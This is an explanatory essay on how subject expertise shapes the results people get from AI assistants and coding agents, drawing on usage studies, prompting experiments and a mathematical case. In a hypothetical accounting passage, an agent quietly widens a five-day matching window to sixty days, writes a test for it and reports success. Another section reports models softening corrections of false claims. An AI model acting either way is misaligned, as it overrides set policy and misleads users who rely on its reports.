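# How subject expertise changes the results people get from AI assistants

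## What counts as expertise, and what is being claimed

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions and carry out work for experts and novices alike. A physician and a patient who ask the same assistant the same question often get different results. People disagree about how much of the difference comes from what each person already knew, and about whether AI makes it larger or smaller. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but a good deal of it comes from people using "expertise" and "gain" in different senses.

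A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that answers a written request, or prompt, with text or code. A prompt may be a five-word question or several pages of instructions. An AI assistant is a product that lets people use a language model by conversation. An agent is an AI assistant that carries out many steps by itself between instructions, such as opening and editing files, running programs, reading the error messages and trying again. The glossary in IT Revolution's *VIBE CODING Audio Supplement* (2025) adds that agents, unlike bare language models, "maintain state", meaning they keep track of where they are in a job. Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, analyzed roughly 400,000 sessions in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) and found that each prompt in Claude Code sets off about ten actions on average and sometimes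 more than a hundred.

### Expertise belongs to a task

Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the task. A novice has little of that knowledge, however skilled they are in other subjects. Anthropic gives two examples to show that expertise depends on the task rather than the job title. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, a programming language, is a beginner at Rust. An accountant who has never used the language Python is an expert at the task of creating a script to reconcile accounts if they know exactly which rules it must enforce and notice the case it mishandles at month-end, even if the agent writes every line.

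Working programmers already sort themselves by which part of the job they know. In *Expertise in the age of AI*, Ayende describes a team lead who used Claude Code to get through most of a month's work in a few days. The lead did only the backend, the part of the software that users never see. For the screens and buttons, the plan was "to let Matt's Claude handle that". Matt led the frontend team. The two leads held similar rank and could use the same Claude, but Matt knew frontend work.

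Years of experience are a poor guide for the same reason. In an April 2025 discussion of the essay *Why LLM-Powered Programming Is More Mech Suit Than Artificial Human*, a programmer who had written code since childhood described using Claude to build a mobile app in an unfamiliar framework. In ten hours, the programmer made about three screens with a few buttons each, and guessed that a regular user of the framework might have finished them in one hour. Another veteran in the same discussion, who had returned to programming after some twenty years in management, said the assistant removed the steep part of learning Pandas, a library for data analysis. Both were novices at the task but knew a lot about related work. That knowledge seems to have helped one more than the other, so "novice" can cover very different people.

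Skill with AI tools is also separate from subject expertise. It includes knowing when to start a fresh conversation, which technologies the models handle well, and how to give an agent the means to test its own work. In the discussion thread *AI has a multiplying effect on existing technical skills*, one experienced developer listed these habits and expected people who cannot program to learn many of them quickly or find them already built into the products. The developer distinguished them from thinking about how the code ought to work and telling the agent, which depends on knowing the subject.

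General ability differs from domain expertise too. In *LLMs reward expertise*, Goedecke (2026), a software engineer at GitHub, prefers familiarity with a particular codebase to a deep general understanding of software systems, because the hard design questions depend on specifics.

### How studies measure it

The easiest way to measure expertise is to ask people how much they know, but people need some knowledge of a subject to judge how well they know it. Tests avoid this problem, but they are better at capturing knowledge that people can put into words. Rousse and Scapini, writing on how experts develop, draw on the Dreyfus model of skill, in which learners gradually stop relying on explicit rules as they grow familiar with a field. If this is right, an expert may see that an answer is wrong before being able to name the rule it breaks, and a written test will miss part of the expert's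 knowledge.

Other studies define expertise by seniority, occupation or background. In *GenAI as an 'exoskeleton'*, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2024) compared management consultants with and without coding experience. They used a knowledge test to see whether people had learned anything from working with ChatGPT, not to classify them by expertise.

The newest method has a language model read the record of a session and rate the user's expertise. Anthropic had Claude place each user on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. A separate step inferred the user's occupation, with instructions not to treat coding alone as evidence of a coding job.

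Success with the same tool varied much more by rated expertise than by occupation, so a researcher who knew only people's job titles would have concluded that background hardly matters. A session counted as a "verified success" if it was judged successful and also showed a hard sign of success, such as passing tests. People in software occupations reached this standard in about 30% of sessions, against 26% for everyone else. When Anthropic instead grouped sessions by rated expertise and adjusted for the kind of work, the rate was 15% for novices and 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher.

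Claude rated the user's expertise from the same transcript that supplied the evidence of success, so a smooth session may have made the user look knowledgeable. Precise directions may also reflect practice with agents rather than knowledge of the subject. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value, month and topic, which helps account for experts choosing different jobs but doesn't address either problem. It also acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable check.

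### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that experts "get more out of AI" may mean any of the following:

- Experts end with better results than novices when both use AI.
- Experts gain more from AI than novices do.
- Experts catch more of the AI's errors.

A gain is a person's result with AI minus a similar person's result without it. Nobody can do the same task for the first time twice, so researchers compare groups, ideally in a randomised trial. Such a trial assigns people by chance to work with or without AI, so that a difference in results can be attributed to the AI.

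Suppose an expert and a novice each face the same 100 questions. Alone, the expert answers 80 correctly and the novice 30. The AI answers 90 correctly. The expert notices 8 of the AI's 10 mistakes and the novice notices 2. Both correct every mistake they notice and leave the AI's correct answers unchanged.

| | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80 | 98 | 18 |
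| Novice | 30 | 92 | 62 |

The expert finishes ahead and catches four times as many errors, but the novice gains more than three times as much from the AI. The middle column of numbers is the relevant one for an employer choosing whom to put on the job. The last column is relevant if the employer has one AI subscription to give out and cares only about the total number of correct answers.

"Gains more" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a larger absolute increase or a larger relative one. If an experienced developer goes from ten finished features a month to twenty and a beginner goes from two to eight, the experienced developer has added more features (ten against six), but the beginner's output has grown by a larger factor (four against two). The developer who listed the habits above drew the same distinction, saying that highly technical people clearly get far more from language models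 in absolute terms but that the relative comparison is less clear.

Subject knowledge can expose errors that a lay viewer would miss. In *The Impossible Backhand*, Dubach describes an AI-generated video of two men playing what looked like a professional tennis match. Dubach would probably have taken it for real footage, but a colleague who had played competitive junior tennis watched the same clip and objected, "That backhand doesn't exist." The example doesn't show how often the colleague would have objected to genuine footage, which matters because someone who rejected everything would also catch every error.

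### The mech suit

In science fiction, a mech is a large machine that a human pilot wears or drives from inside. The idea behind the comparison is older than language models. In 1962 the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart set out a programme for "augmenting human intellect", which he defined partly as "increasing the capability of a person to approach a complex problem situation". *AI as Cognitive Amplifier* (2025) traces the tradition of intelligence amplification to that framework. In this tradition, the goal is to reach results that neither the person nor the machine could reach alone.

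The April 2025 mech suit essay applies the image to programming. It divides a developer's time into deciding why to do something, deciding what to build, and writing the code. The essay contends that Claude has cut the time spent writing code to nearly zero, while purpose and design remain with the developer. It predicts that the developers who thrive will be those who understand both what the tools can do and where they fail.

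Readers of the essay objected to its division between the "what" and the "how". One replied that writing code had always been the easy part, which would mean that AI saves less work than the essay supposes. Others said that they understand a problem by tinkering with it in code. This is the more serious objection to the mech suit comparison, because a programmer who hands over the "how" may then understand the "what" less well. A programmer posting as antirez agreed that the model gives a boost, but only to people who inspect and reshape what it writes. In this view, agents such as Claude Code serve a different goal, which is to let people create a project without much coding.

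A year later the web developer Josh Comeau reached for a similar image. Comeau (2026), in *The elephant in the room*, compares AI tools to Iron Man's suit: "It can do incredible things, but not on its own." His chief example is Matt Perry, the author of several animation libraries, who aimed to close 60 issues in the first quarter of 2026 and closed 160. Perry also finished in one January afternoon a major restructuring that he had planned for the spring. Against this Comeau sets a person on a forum for "vibe coding", which Simon Willison's *Agentic Engineering Patterns* defines as coding while paying no attention to the code. That person had produced three basic working products, then spent three hours prompting over a fault that took thirty seconds to fix by hand once somebody looked at the file. Comeau concludes that AI has a "multiplying effect" on technical skill. (The same newsletter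 advertises his programming course.)

The contrast supports the claim that experts end with better results. It gives weaker support to the claim that they gain more from AI, because Perry was formidable before AI. A reader discussing Comeau's piece also pointed out that people who now stall after a first working version were not getting that far before.

Saying that AI multiplies what a person achieves is, taken literally, a strong claim. If a person achieves *x* alone and AI multiplies that by *k*, they achieve *kx*, a gain of (*k* − 1)*x*. People who start higher therefore gain more, and the gap between expert and novice grows *k*-fold. With *k* = 2, the developer above goes from ten features to twenty and the beginner from two to four, so the gap between them grows from eight to sixteen.

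Meub uses the same image in *Vibe Coding Tools are a BattleMech* without drawing that conclusion. Meub no longer writes code every day and feels faster and stronger with the tools, but observes that many experienced engineers find them clunky. Those engineers were already effective without the tools and have to relearn their instincts to use them.

"Exoskeleton" is even more ambiguous, because writers use it for two nearly opposite ideas. Kasava, a software vendor, means a device that supports people in work they already do, such as the vests that give workers at Ford plants 5 to 15 pounds of help per arm with overhead lifting they still do some 4,600 times a day. Candelon and colleagues mean a device that lends people strength they lack, as when consultants used ChatGPT for data-science tasks they couldn't do alone and didn't learn to do.

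### AI in place of understanding

The opposing view is that AI can supply the understanding itself. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) gives the automatic transmission as an earlier example of a tool that replaces human expertise in a particular function. Most new drivers will never have to master a clutch to reach their destinations, because the transmission does that work for them instead of multiplying their skill.

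Applied to language models, the argument is that everyone has access to the same ones, so if the model holds the knowledge, a person only needs to ask for the result. Goedecke states this view in order to reject it, but others report acting on it. Platformer's *Claude Code for writers* describes building a website and then a series of working tools with no understanding of the underlying code, and the writer was "not certain it matters".

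A former product manager in the discussion of Comeau's piece, who can barely write code, had been building internal business tools with language models since GPT-4. At first the model would break things and the manager could not get it to fix them. Later models could fix the problem if the manager suggested where it might be. With Claude Opus 4.7, the manager usually only had to say what was broken. The manager noted that these were simple tools with a single user, but each generation of models needed less help. Evidence that experts do better with today's models therefore cannot by itself show that the need for expertise will last.

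Some advocates extend the argument to whole professions. As Automation Alley (2026) recounts, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer argued that AI was about to go from helpful tool to serious substitute in law, medicine, finance and other fields, as it had in software. Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* replied that most knowledge work, unlike a bounded software task, takes place in organisations full of politics, relationships and ambiguity. Miessler (2026), in *Exactly Why and How AI Will Replace Knowledge Work*, thinks people take comfort in a mistaken belief that AI lacks the understanding to replace them. But AI can replace a worker's understanding without replacing the worker. The product manager still chooses and uses the tools but no longer needs to diagnose their faults.

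Under pure substitution, everyone ends at the AI's level, *m*, so a person who starts at *x* gains *m* − *x*, and those who start lowest gain the most. If *m* is twenty features a month, the beginner, who starts at two, gains eighteen and the developer, who starts at ten, gains ten, which closes the gap between them.

Both pictures can be true of the same piece of work. Hugging Face's *What's Software 3.0?* summarises a 2025 talk in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the Iron Man suit to argue for tools that enhance people, and also said that everyone is now a programmer because everyone speaks a natural language. The accountant with the reconciliation script fits both descriptions. The agent stands in for the Python that the accountant never learned, and it lets the accountant apply knowledge of the rules to a job that once needed a programmer. People still disagree about whether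 AI will eventually stand in for knowledge of the rules too. Anthropic suggests that if the advantage of expert users shrinks over time, models are probably starting to supply the judgement that people now bring.

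## How subject knowledge changes the request and the answer

The accountant with the reconciliation script has to describe the job before an agent can start on it. Someone who has never closed a month's books could ask for the same script in one sentence:

> Write a Python script that compares my bank statement with my accounts and shows what doesn't match.

An accountant might write this instead:

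> Write a Python script that reconciles the March bank statement to the cash account in our ledger. Match entries on amount and reference, and let the bank's date fall up to five working days after ours. Use each entry only once. One bank deposit can cover several customer receipts with the same batch number. List uncleared cheques and deposits in transit separately from errors. Never add a balancing entry; print any remaining difference.

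Both prompts are invented, but the bookkeeping in them is ordinary. Each phrase the accountant adds rules out a script that would run without errors but give a bad result.

| The accountant's phrase | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| "to the cash account in our ledger" | A comparison with the sales invoices or the whole ledger, where many entries never pass through the bank |
| "up to five working days after ours" | A script that requires identical dates, and so reports a payment recorded on Monday and cleared on Wednesday as two errors |
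| "Use each entry only once" | Two £50 payments matched to a single £50 line on the statement, which would hide a missing payment |
| "One bank deposit can cover several customer receipts" | One-to-one matching, which would report every batched deposit as unexplained |
| "separately from errors" | One long list in which ordinary delays bury the mistakes |
| "Never add a balancing entry" | A script that makes the totals agree by inserting the missing amount |

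The word "reconciles" matters most because it changes the question. The novice asks for the differences between two lists, but two correct lists usually differ at the end of a month because cheques take time to clear. A model could answer that question flawlessly and still produce a page of mismatches, most of them harmless. The accountant asks for an explanation of the gap between two balances, so that only the unexplained part needs attention.

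Other phrases name a method (match on amount and reference) or set a limit (each entry once). The batch numbers are specific to this firm and its bank. "Deposits in transit" is an accounting term for money the firm has recorded but the bank has not yet shown, and using it saves the accountant a paragraph of explanation.

A strong model probably doesn't need all of this. Bookkeeping textbooks explain bank reconciliation, so a model given that term may separate delays from errors without being asked, and an agent with access to the files may notice the batch numbers. But the five-day window is the firm's own choice, so a model couldn't work it out from accounting knowledge alone. Familiarity with a codebase helps in the same way, by letting a programmer ask, in Goedecke's example, "but don't we already do X?"

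*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined whether beginning programmers' prompts fail because of missing information or clumsy wording. The researchers varied the technical vocabulary in prompts that students had written and traced how the students edited their prompts after a failure. Poor vocabulary correlated with failure but did little to cause it. The information in the prompt predicted success, and students who got stuck tended to make trivial edits instead of adding what was missing. The models studied are now several generations old, and newer ones should handle clumsy wording even better, though that doesn't mean they can do without the information.

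### One model, four levels of knowledge

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the model the same and changed the knowledge in the prompt. It tested agents on interactive proofs, in which a prover has to convince a verifier of a claim by answering the verifier's challenges.

Suppose a prover claims that two graphs (networks of points joined by lines) are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which it was. A prover that can tell the graphs apart is right every time. If the graphs were the same, the prover could only guess, and would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent rounds. The benchmark caps the chance that a false claim passes at 1 in 2²³, or about one in eight million.

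An agent running GPT-5.6-Terra attempted 40 such multi-round tasks from six problem families, with ten minutes per task. Shu and colleagues wrote three kinds of extra guidance to represent three kinds of user.

| Prompt | What it added to the task description | Tasks passed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 9 |
| Engineer | How to run the job: time checkpoints, saving the verifier's messages, leaving time for the final submission | 14 |
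| Student | A general method for that family of problem | 9 |
| Expert | The Student's advice, plus how this particular case was built and a strategy for it | 22 |

For the graph problem, the Student prompt recommends finding a property that relabelling cannot change and suggests several to try. The Expert prompt for one case adds that the graphs contain repeated 16-point blocks, built from either the Shrikhande graph or the rook's graph. These two are easy to confuse because in both, every point has six neighbours and any two points have exactly two neighbours in common. Only the rook's graph contains sets of four points that are all joined to one another, so the prompt includes instructions to recover the blocks and count those sets. The agent still has to find the blocks, write the code and complete the protocol.

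Surprisingly, the Student prompt's general advice on the textbook method for the family did not help the agent complete more proofs. The number of tasks on which its core method was inadequate fell from 24 to 18, but the number on which it failed despite a broadly correct approach rose from 7 to 13. The Expert prompt also contains this advice, so the rise from 9 to 22 completed proofs comes from what it adds about the particular case. Luck is unlikely to explain the rise, because the model completed an average of 9.3 of these tasks over three separate runs with ordinary prompts and hardly varied.

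GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model from the same family, averaged 21 of the 40 with no expert guidance. On these tasks, expert knowledge in the prompt helped about as much as using a better model. This supports the amplifier and substitution views equally well, since a user with no knowledge of graphs could have got the same improvement by switching models. Shu and colleagues didn't report Sol's results with the Expert prompts, which would show whether the advantage of knowledge shrinks as models improve.

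The researchers wrote the prompts in this experiment, without real experts or students, and the Expert prompts included how each puzzle was generated. An actual graph theorist would receive two anonymous networks and have to recognise the construction, which might take days or never happen. The 22 therefore measures how much such knowledge helps once it is in the prompt, not how often an expert would have it or think to include it. The baseline is also artificial, but in a way that may understate the benefit of expertise, because it fully specified the problem and the protocol, whereas a real novice may well describe the task wrongly.

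### Terence Tao's questions

One example of an expert using AI is a published conversation between ChatGPT and Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, about the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture dates back to 1884 and took its current form in 1939, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of *n* complex numbers into another such list. If the Jacobian, a determinant built from the map's derivatives, is a non-zero constant, the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture held that a single polynomial map would then undo it everywhere.

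In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the model Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The map has a Jacobian of −2 at every point, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Checking this takes a few minutes, but understanding why such a map exists is harder. Tao worked out an explanation in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. By Tao's count, 1,299 coefficients had to be zero at the same time, although a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao discloses at the end of the post that a chatbot was used to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

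Goedecke, reading the conversation as a programmer, noticed how little Tao wrote. Tao responds only to the gist of a long answer. When something looks wrong, Tao says things like "this looks more complex than I was hoping for" rather than contradicting the model. Tao also makes several of the leaps in the argument and almost never takes the model's advice about where to go next.

Two of the messages, quoted in benn's essay *Brute intelligence*, are short for how much they contain. In one, Tao understands why a five-dimensional version of the Jacobian has a simple form, but asks why it stays simple when reduced to three dimensions. Tao adds, "I would have expected some sort of Schur's complement type operation to appear." A Schur complement is what remains of a large matrix after one eliminates a block of its variables. By mentioning it, Tao tells the model what kind of explanation would be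 satisfying and gives it a specific expectation to confirm or correct, so merely redoing the calculation would be a useless reply.

The indirect pushback works similarly. A person who says "that's wrong" must be fairly sure, and may push the model into abandoning something correct. Saying "more complex than I was hoping for" leaves open whether the answer or the expectation is at fault. But the remark is only useful from someone whose expectations about complexity are well founded. A novice could copy the sentence but wouldn't know when to use it. Goedecke says that the tips don't help without the mathematics, and that even unlimited use of the model would not have got Goedecke to the same place.

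We can't tell from one admired conversation how much Tao's knowledge added, because nobody ran the same inquiry without it. And benn also describes a conversation that suggests such knowledge may matter less. Dmitry Rybin, a mathematician and startup founder, used ChatGPT the same week to disprove a different conjecture. Rybin's first message included the instruction "You should do a breakthrough". The next three urged the model to continue and contained almost no mathematics.

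Rybin's knowledge did matter at the start and the end. Rybin knew of a conjecture worth attacking, and kept asking for a "complete unconditional counterexample", which excludes partial results and results that rest on unproved assumptions. As benn observes, evaluating the result also took training. In between, the model needed no guidance. Tao's case differed largely because of the task. A counterexample is either valid or not, so the model can propose and test candidates until one works. Tao wanted an explanation with as few miracles in it as possible, and only Tao could say when it had become simple enough. An expert can therefore leave the model to work alone on a goal that a test can check, but has to stay involved when success depends on the expert's own judgement.

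### Sophisticated prompts and sophisticated answers

Goedecke also noticed that ChatGPT's replies to Tao were much more concise than its replies to his own mathematical questions. Goedecke thinks Tao's wording signals expertise, which leads the model to respond as if talking with a mathematician rather than explaining to an amateur.

Large-scale usage data show a similar pattern. For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompts, and how many to understand Claude's responses. The regional averages of the two measures had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across the 50 US states, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Anthropic interprets this to mean that Claude can give highly sophisticated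 responses but tends to do so only when the prompt is sophisticated.

The same correlation would appear even if wording had no effect. A question about the tax treatment of a merger takes some education to understand however it is phrased, and so does any adequate answer. A country whose users ask more such questions will score higher on both measures. Averaging by country also largely cancels out the differences between individual users, so a correlation of 0.9 between countries is compatible with a much weaker one between people. Claude rated both sides of each conversation, so any quirk in how it judges reading level would affect both ratings. Isolating the effect of wording would require asking the same question at several levels of sophistication and comparing the replies. Anthropic warns that its measures may be proxies for other conditions, and notes that a developer could instruct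 a model to use simple language with everyone.

Years of schooling measure how hard a text is to read and are a poor guide to whether it helped. In the same data, Claude judged conversations successful about 70% of the time when the task needed less than a high-school education and 66% when it needed a college education. Countries with more sophisticated prompts had lower success rates, perhaps because their users attempt harder tasks. US states with more sophisticated prompts had higher success rates, but this relation was indistinguishable from noise after Anthropic adjusted for other features of the conversations.

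In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) compared users by how long they had used Claude. Those with six months or more wrote prompts at a 6% higher education level and had a 10% higher success rate, which their choice of tasks and their country did not explain. They may have learned to use the tool, or early users may have been more capable to begin with. Neither would be an effect of subject knowledge itself.

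### Cheaper ways to sound like an expert

If a specialist's vocabulary gets a specialist's answer, a novice might get one by telling the model to act as a specialist. Assigning a role, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist", is among the best-known pieces of prompting advice. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this advice on 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question with no role, with a general expert role, and with more specific roles that software picked from a set of 38 using two different methods. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced each one.

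| | No role | General expert | Best-matched role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Average of all six measures | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The roles made answers deeper and harder to read without changing their accuracy. Matched roles helped a little on requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, where the added caution helped. On requests for an explanation, the plain prompt scored higher, at 4.44 to 4.32. Two caveats are that GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024 and that a model acting as judge may mistake jargon for depth. The result still makes sense, because the sentence about the cardiologist sets the register but gives the model no information about the patient. In the reconciliation example, "you are a senior accountant" might well produce a list of deposits in transit,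 but the model would still have to guess the five-day window.

A role prompt also works against novices in one respect, because they most need a clear answer. Software could instead estimate how much the user knows and pitch the answer accordingly. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had 40 students send a chatbot 1,270 queries about chemistry, computer science and business, rating their own expertise each time on a five-level scale. A model then estimated the level from the query's wording and the typing rhythm, since experts type their field's technical terms faster and more evenly. Given ten examples from the same person, its estimates were off by 0.40 of a level on average. Wording alone gave an error of 0.49, so most of the evidence came from the wording.

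Park and colleagues compare their method with the best earlier one, which had an error of 1.16. That baseline is too easy to beat, because just over half of the queries came from self-rated novices. Guessing "novice" every time would have given an error of only about 0.95 across the dataset. The new method's error is well below that too.

Participants also preferred answers written for their level, rating their satisfaction 4.36 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for ordinary answers. Those answers were based on the level participants reported themselves, so the improvement shows what good matching could achieve, not what the estimates from typing achieved. Satisfaction ratings also don't measure correctness, since a novice may be happy with a simpler answer to the wrong question.

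A model can get missing information by asking clarifying questions. It could ask the novice bookkeeper whether one deposit ever covers several receipts, and the novice could check a statement. This should work well for local facts that the user can look up but didn't know were relevant, much as a doctor's questions bring out symptoms that a patient might not mention to a chatbot. It should work less well when the answer takes judgement. If the model asks how many days' delay to allow, the novice may pick a number at random, and the script will then apply it as the firm's policy. The model also has to detect that information is missing, which is hardest for facts peculiar to one firm.

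### When the prompt contains a mistake

Prompts can also contain false information, and a novice is less likely to notice it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines how seven models respond to such prompts. Its 2,685 false statements, in five languages, came from wrong answers on a multiple-choice test and appeared in three kinds of prompt. One asked directly whether the statement was true. In another, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms or study resources related to the statement. In the third, a professor asked for academic papers related to it.

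The models objected less often when the false statement was part of a request for something else. Across the student and professor prompts, 65.3% of responses contained some objection. Many of these objections were hard to spot, and 29.4% of all responses mixed objection with agreement or praise. When the models objected, they appeared to state the error plainly to the student more often than to the professor, who got more hedging. Models also deferred more to a claim from a textbook than to the same claim from a friend.

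A self-described expert may get a gentler correction than a novice, which would be a disadvantage of sounding knowledgeable. But the student and the professor made different requests, which could also explain the difference. A model asked to find papers on a false claim may discuss it as a contested hypothesis because papers are written that way, whoever is asking. Having both users make the same request would show whether the gentler correction comes from the claimed expertise or the request.

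Even when the assistant corrects the student, the correction may not change the student's mind. In a second part of *Pushback in a Haystack*, 300 people rated how accurate some false statements were, read a model's response to each, and rated them again. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably moved ratings in the right direction. English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time after an explicit refutation and 28.7% of the time after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only agreement followed by indirect pushback had a significant effect. The responses averaged about 47 lines, and the objection took up two or three of those lines.

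Someone who knows enough to doubt the statement can avoid most of this by asking whether it is true, since that prompt drew the most objections, but a novice has no reason to ask.

Models can also wrongly reject a true premise. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, a couple of days after Alpöge's discovery, whether most mathematicians had believed the Jacobian conjecture before a counterexample turned up. Claude replied that the premise was mistaken and the conjecture was still open, and offered to look at a source. The news was presumably too recent to be in its training data. Cook already knew about the counterexample, but a student who had only heard a rumour of it would have received the kind of plain, explicit refutation that changes people's minds.

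## Steering an AI agent through a long task

A chatbot user can read each answer before asking the next question, but an agent may take dozens of actions before the user looks at the result. Each action builds on earlier ones, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

Suppose an agent working on the accountant's reconciliation script reads the date 04/03 on the bank statement as 3 April instead of 4 March. Many payments now fall outside the five-day window and match nothing in the ledger. The agent decides that the window is too narrow and widens it to sixty days. Almost everything now matches, but the script has paired March's rent with February's entry because both have the same amount and reference. The agent writes a test for the new window, the test passes, and the agent reports that the accounts reconcile. An accountant who sees "sixty days" in the summary knows that bank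 payments don't take two months to clear, and asks about the dates. A novice may not notice the problem, because the script is finished and lists few differences.

Such mistakes are more likely in longer chains of actions. If each action had a 1% chance of introducing an uncorrected error, a chain of 10 actions would be free of errors about 90% of the time, and a chain of 100 about 37%. Agents do better than this when an error causes a failed test or an error message, because they can read the message and try again, but they would encounter nothing that contradicts a sixty-day window.

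The person sets the goal, chooses between approaches, defines what counts as finished, and steps in when the work goes wrong. Subject knowledge helps with all of these. The agent in the example treated "everything matches" as finished, but the accountant would have asked for an explanation of every remaining difference.

It is easiest to step in before the agent has changed anything. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. Some agents can present a plan before they edit any files. The action that ends this planning stage made up 0.1% of all the agents' actions, but 14.7% of the last actions before a user interrupted. Users often stopped the agent just as it was about to carry out its plan.

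Users can't rely on the agent to ask before it acts. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns (a turn is one prompt and the work that follows it), while users interrupted or pushed back on about half of their prompts. Other products pause more. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang) reports that Perplexity's agent Computer paused for the user at least once in 38% of sessions, most often to request approval. A pause helps only if the user can judge the proposed step, and a novice might well approve the sixty-day window.

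Another way to keep control is to hand over the work in pieces. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes observations of 19 developers using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Those who delegated a whole task succeeded less often than those who split it into subtasks. Splitting a task gives the person more chances to catch mistakes, but they need to know what its parts are to split it sensibly. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), the main barrier was that the agent lacked the developers' tacit knowledge, which is what they knew about their projects but had never written down. One developer in *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) complained that the agent did not understand the implications of earlier bad code and kept "doubling down by adding more code".

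### People plan and Claude executes

Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code shows how people and an agent divide such work on a much larger scale, using roughly 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. About 56% of the sessions involved writing, fixing or testing code or coordinating other agents. Another 17% involved running software, and the rest involved planning, exploring, analysing data or writing documents. A typical session had about four turns.

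Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and listed the meaningful decisions. It sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take or when the job is finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to edit or which commands to run. It credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. *More Than Productivity?* (Tang, Zhao and Karahanna, 2026) describes a similar change in developers' work, from implementing towards upstream decisions.

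These percentages give every decision equal weight, but one choice about what the script must prove may matter more than fifty choices about file names. Planning can also be hard to distinguish from execution. Changing a 5 to a 60 in the code looks like execution, but it overrides the firm's policy on late payments. A user can therefore make most of the planning decisions and still lose control of an important one.

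Claude also took more actions per prompt when it made more of the decisions. Each prompt led to about 8 actions when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

The same model rated each user's expertise. In Anthropic's examples, a novice gives generic instructions, while an expert's instructions show deep knowledge of the codebase and the systems around it. A typical novice prompt led to about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for a typical expert prompt.

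Experts got more than twice as many actions and five times as many words from Claude as novices did. Much of that difference comes from the circumstances in which the two groups use Claude. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, Anthropic found that each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more output.

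The remaining difference may arise because a precise instruction lets the agent do more before it needs another. But a long chain of actions is not by itself a sign of success, since a vague request that leaves the planning to Claude can also produce one.

### Success, trouble and giving up

Anthropic measured success in two ways. For judged success, a model read the whole transcript and decided whether the user had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at their goal. The analysis left out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal. Verified success required a full success plus evidence, such as a passing test, a commit (a recorded change to a project's code) that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

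If the accountant gets a working script and leaves without commenting, the session may count as a judged success but not a verified one. The script with the sixty-day window could count as verified because its test passed.

Anthropic also looked at sessions that "hit trouble", where the transcript showed solid evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. It called a troubled session abandoned if the user did not even partly succeed and the session produced no code.

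| | Novices | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

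Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the subject brings most of the benefit and that deep specialisation adds only a little more. Moving from novice to intermediate adds at least 13 percentage points of verified success, while moving from intermediate to expert adds at most 5. In the accounting example, someone who has closed the books a few times would probably question the sixty-day window as readily as a partner in an accountancy firm would.

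The curve could also flatten because the model misclassifies many intermediates as experts, or experts as intermediates. This would bring the two groups' average results closer together even if real experts do much better. In addition, a group already at 91% on the measure of partial success has little room to improve.

The figures for troubled sessions are harder to interpret, because experts got into trouble less often and on harder problems. The average estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. Harder problems should lower the experts' recovery rate, so the gap between 4% and 15% may understate how much expertise helps. But a novice who gets stuck on a routine problem may be struggling for a reason other than a lack of expertise, such as a badly configured computer.

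The label "abandoned" is also a guess about what the user did. It would apply to someone who asked for an explanation of some code and never got a useful one, however long they persisted, and to someone who closed a muddled session and solved the problem in a new one.

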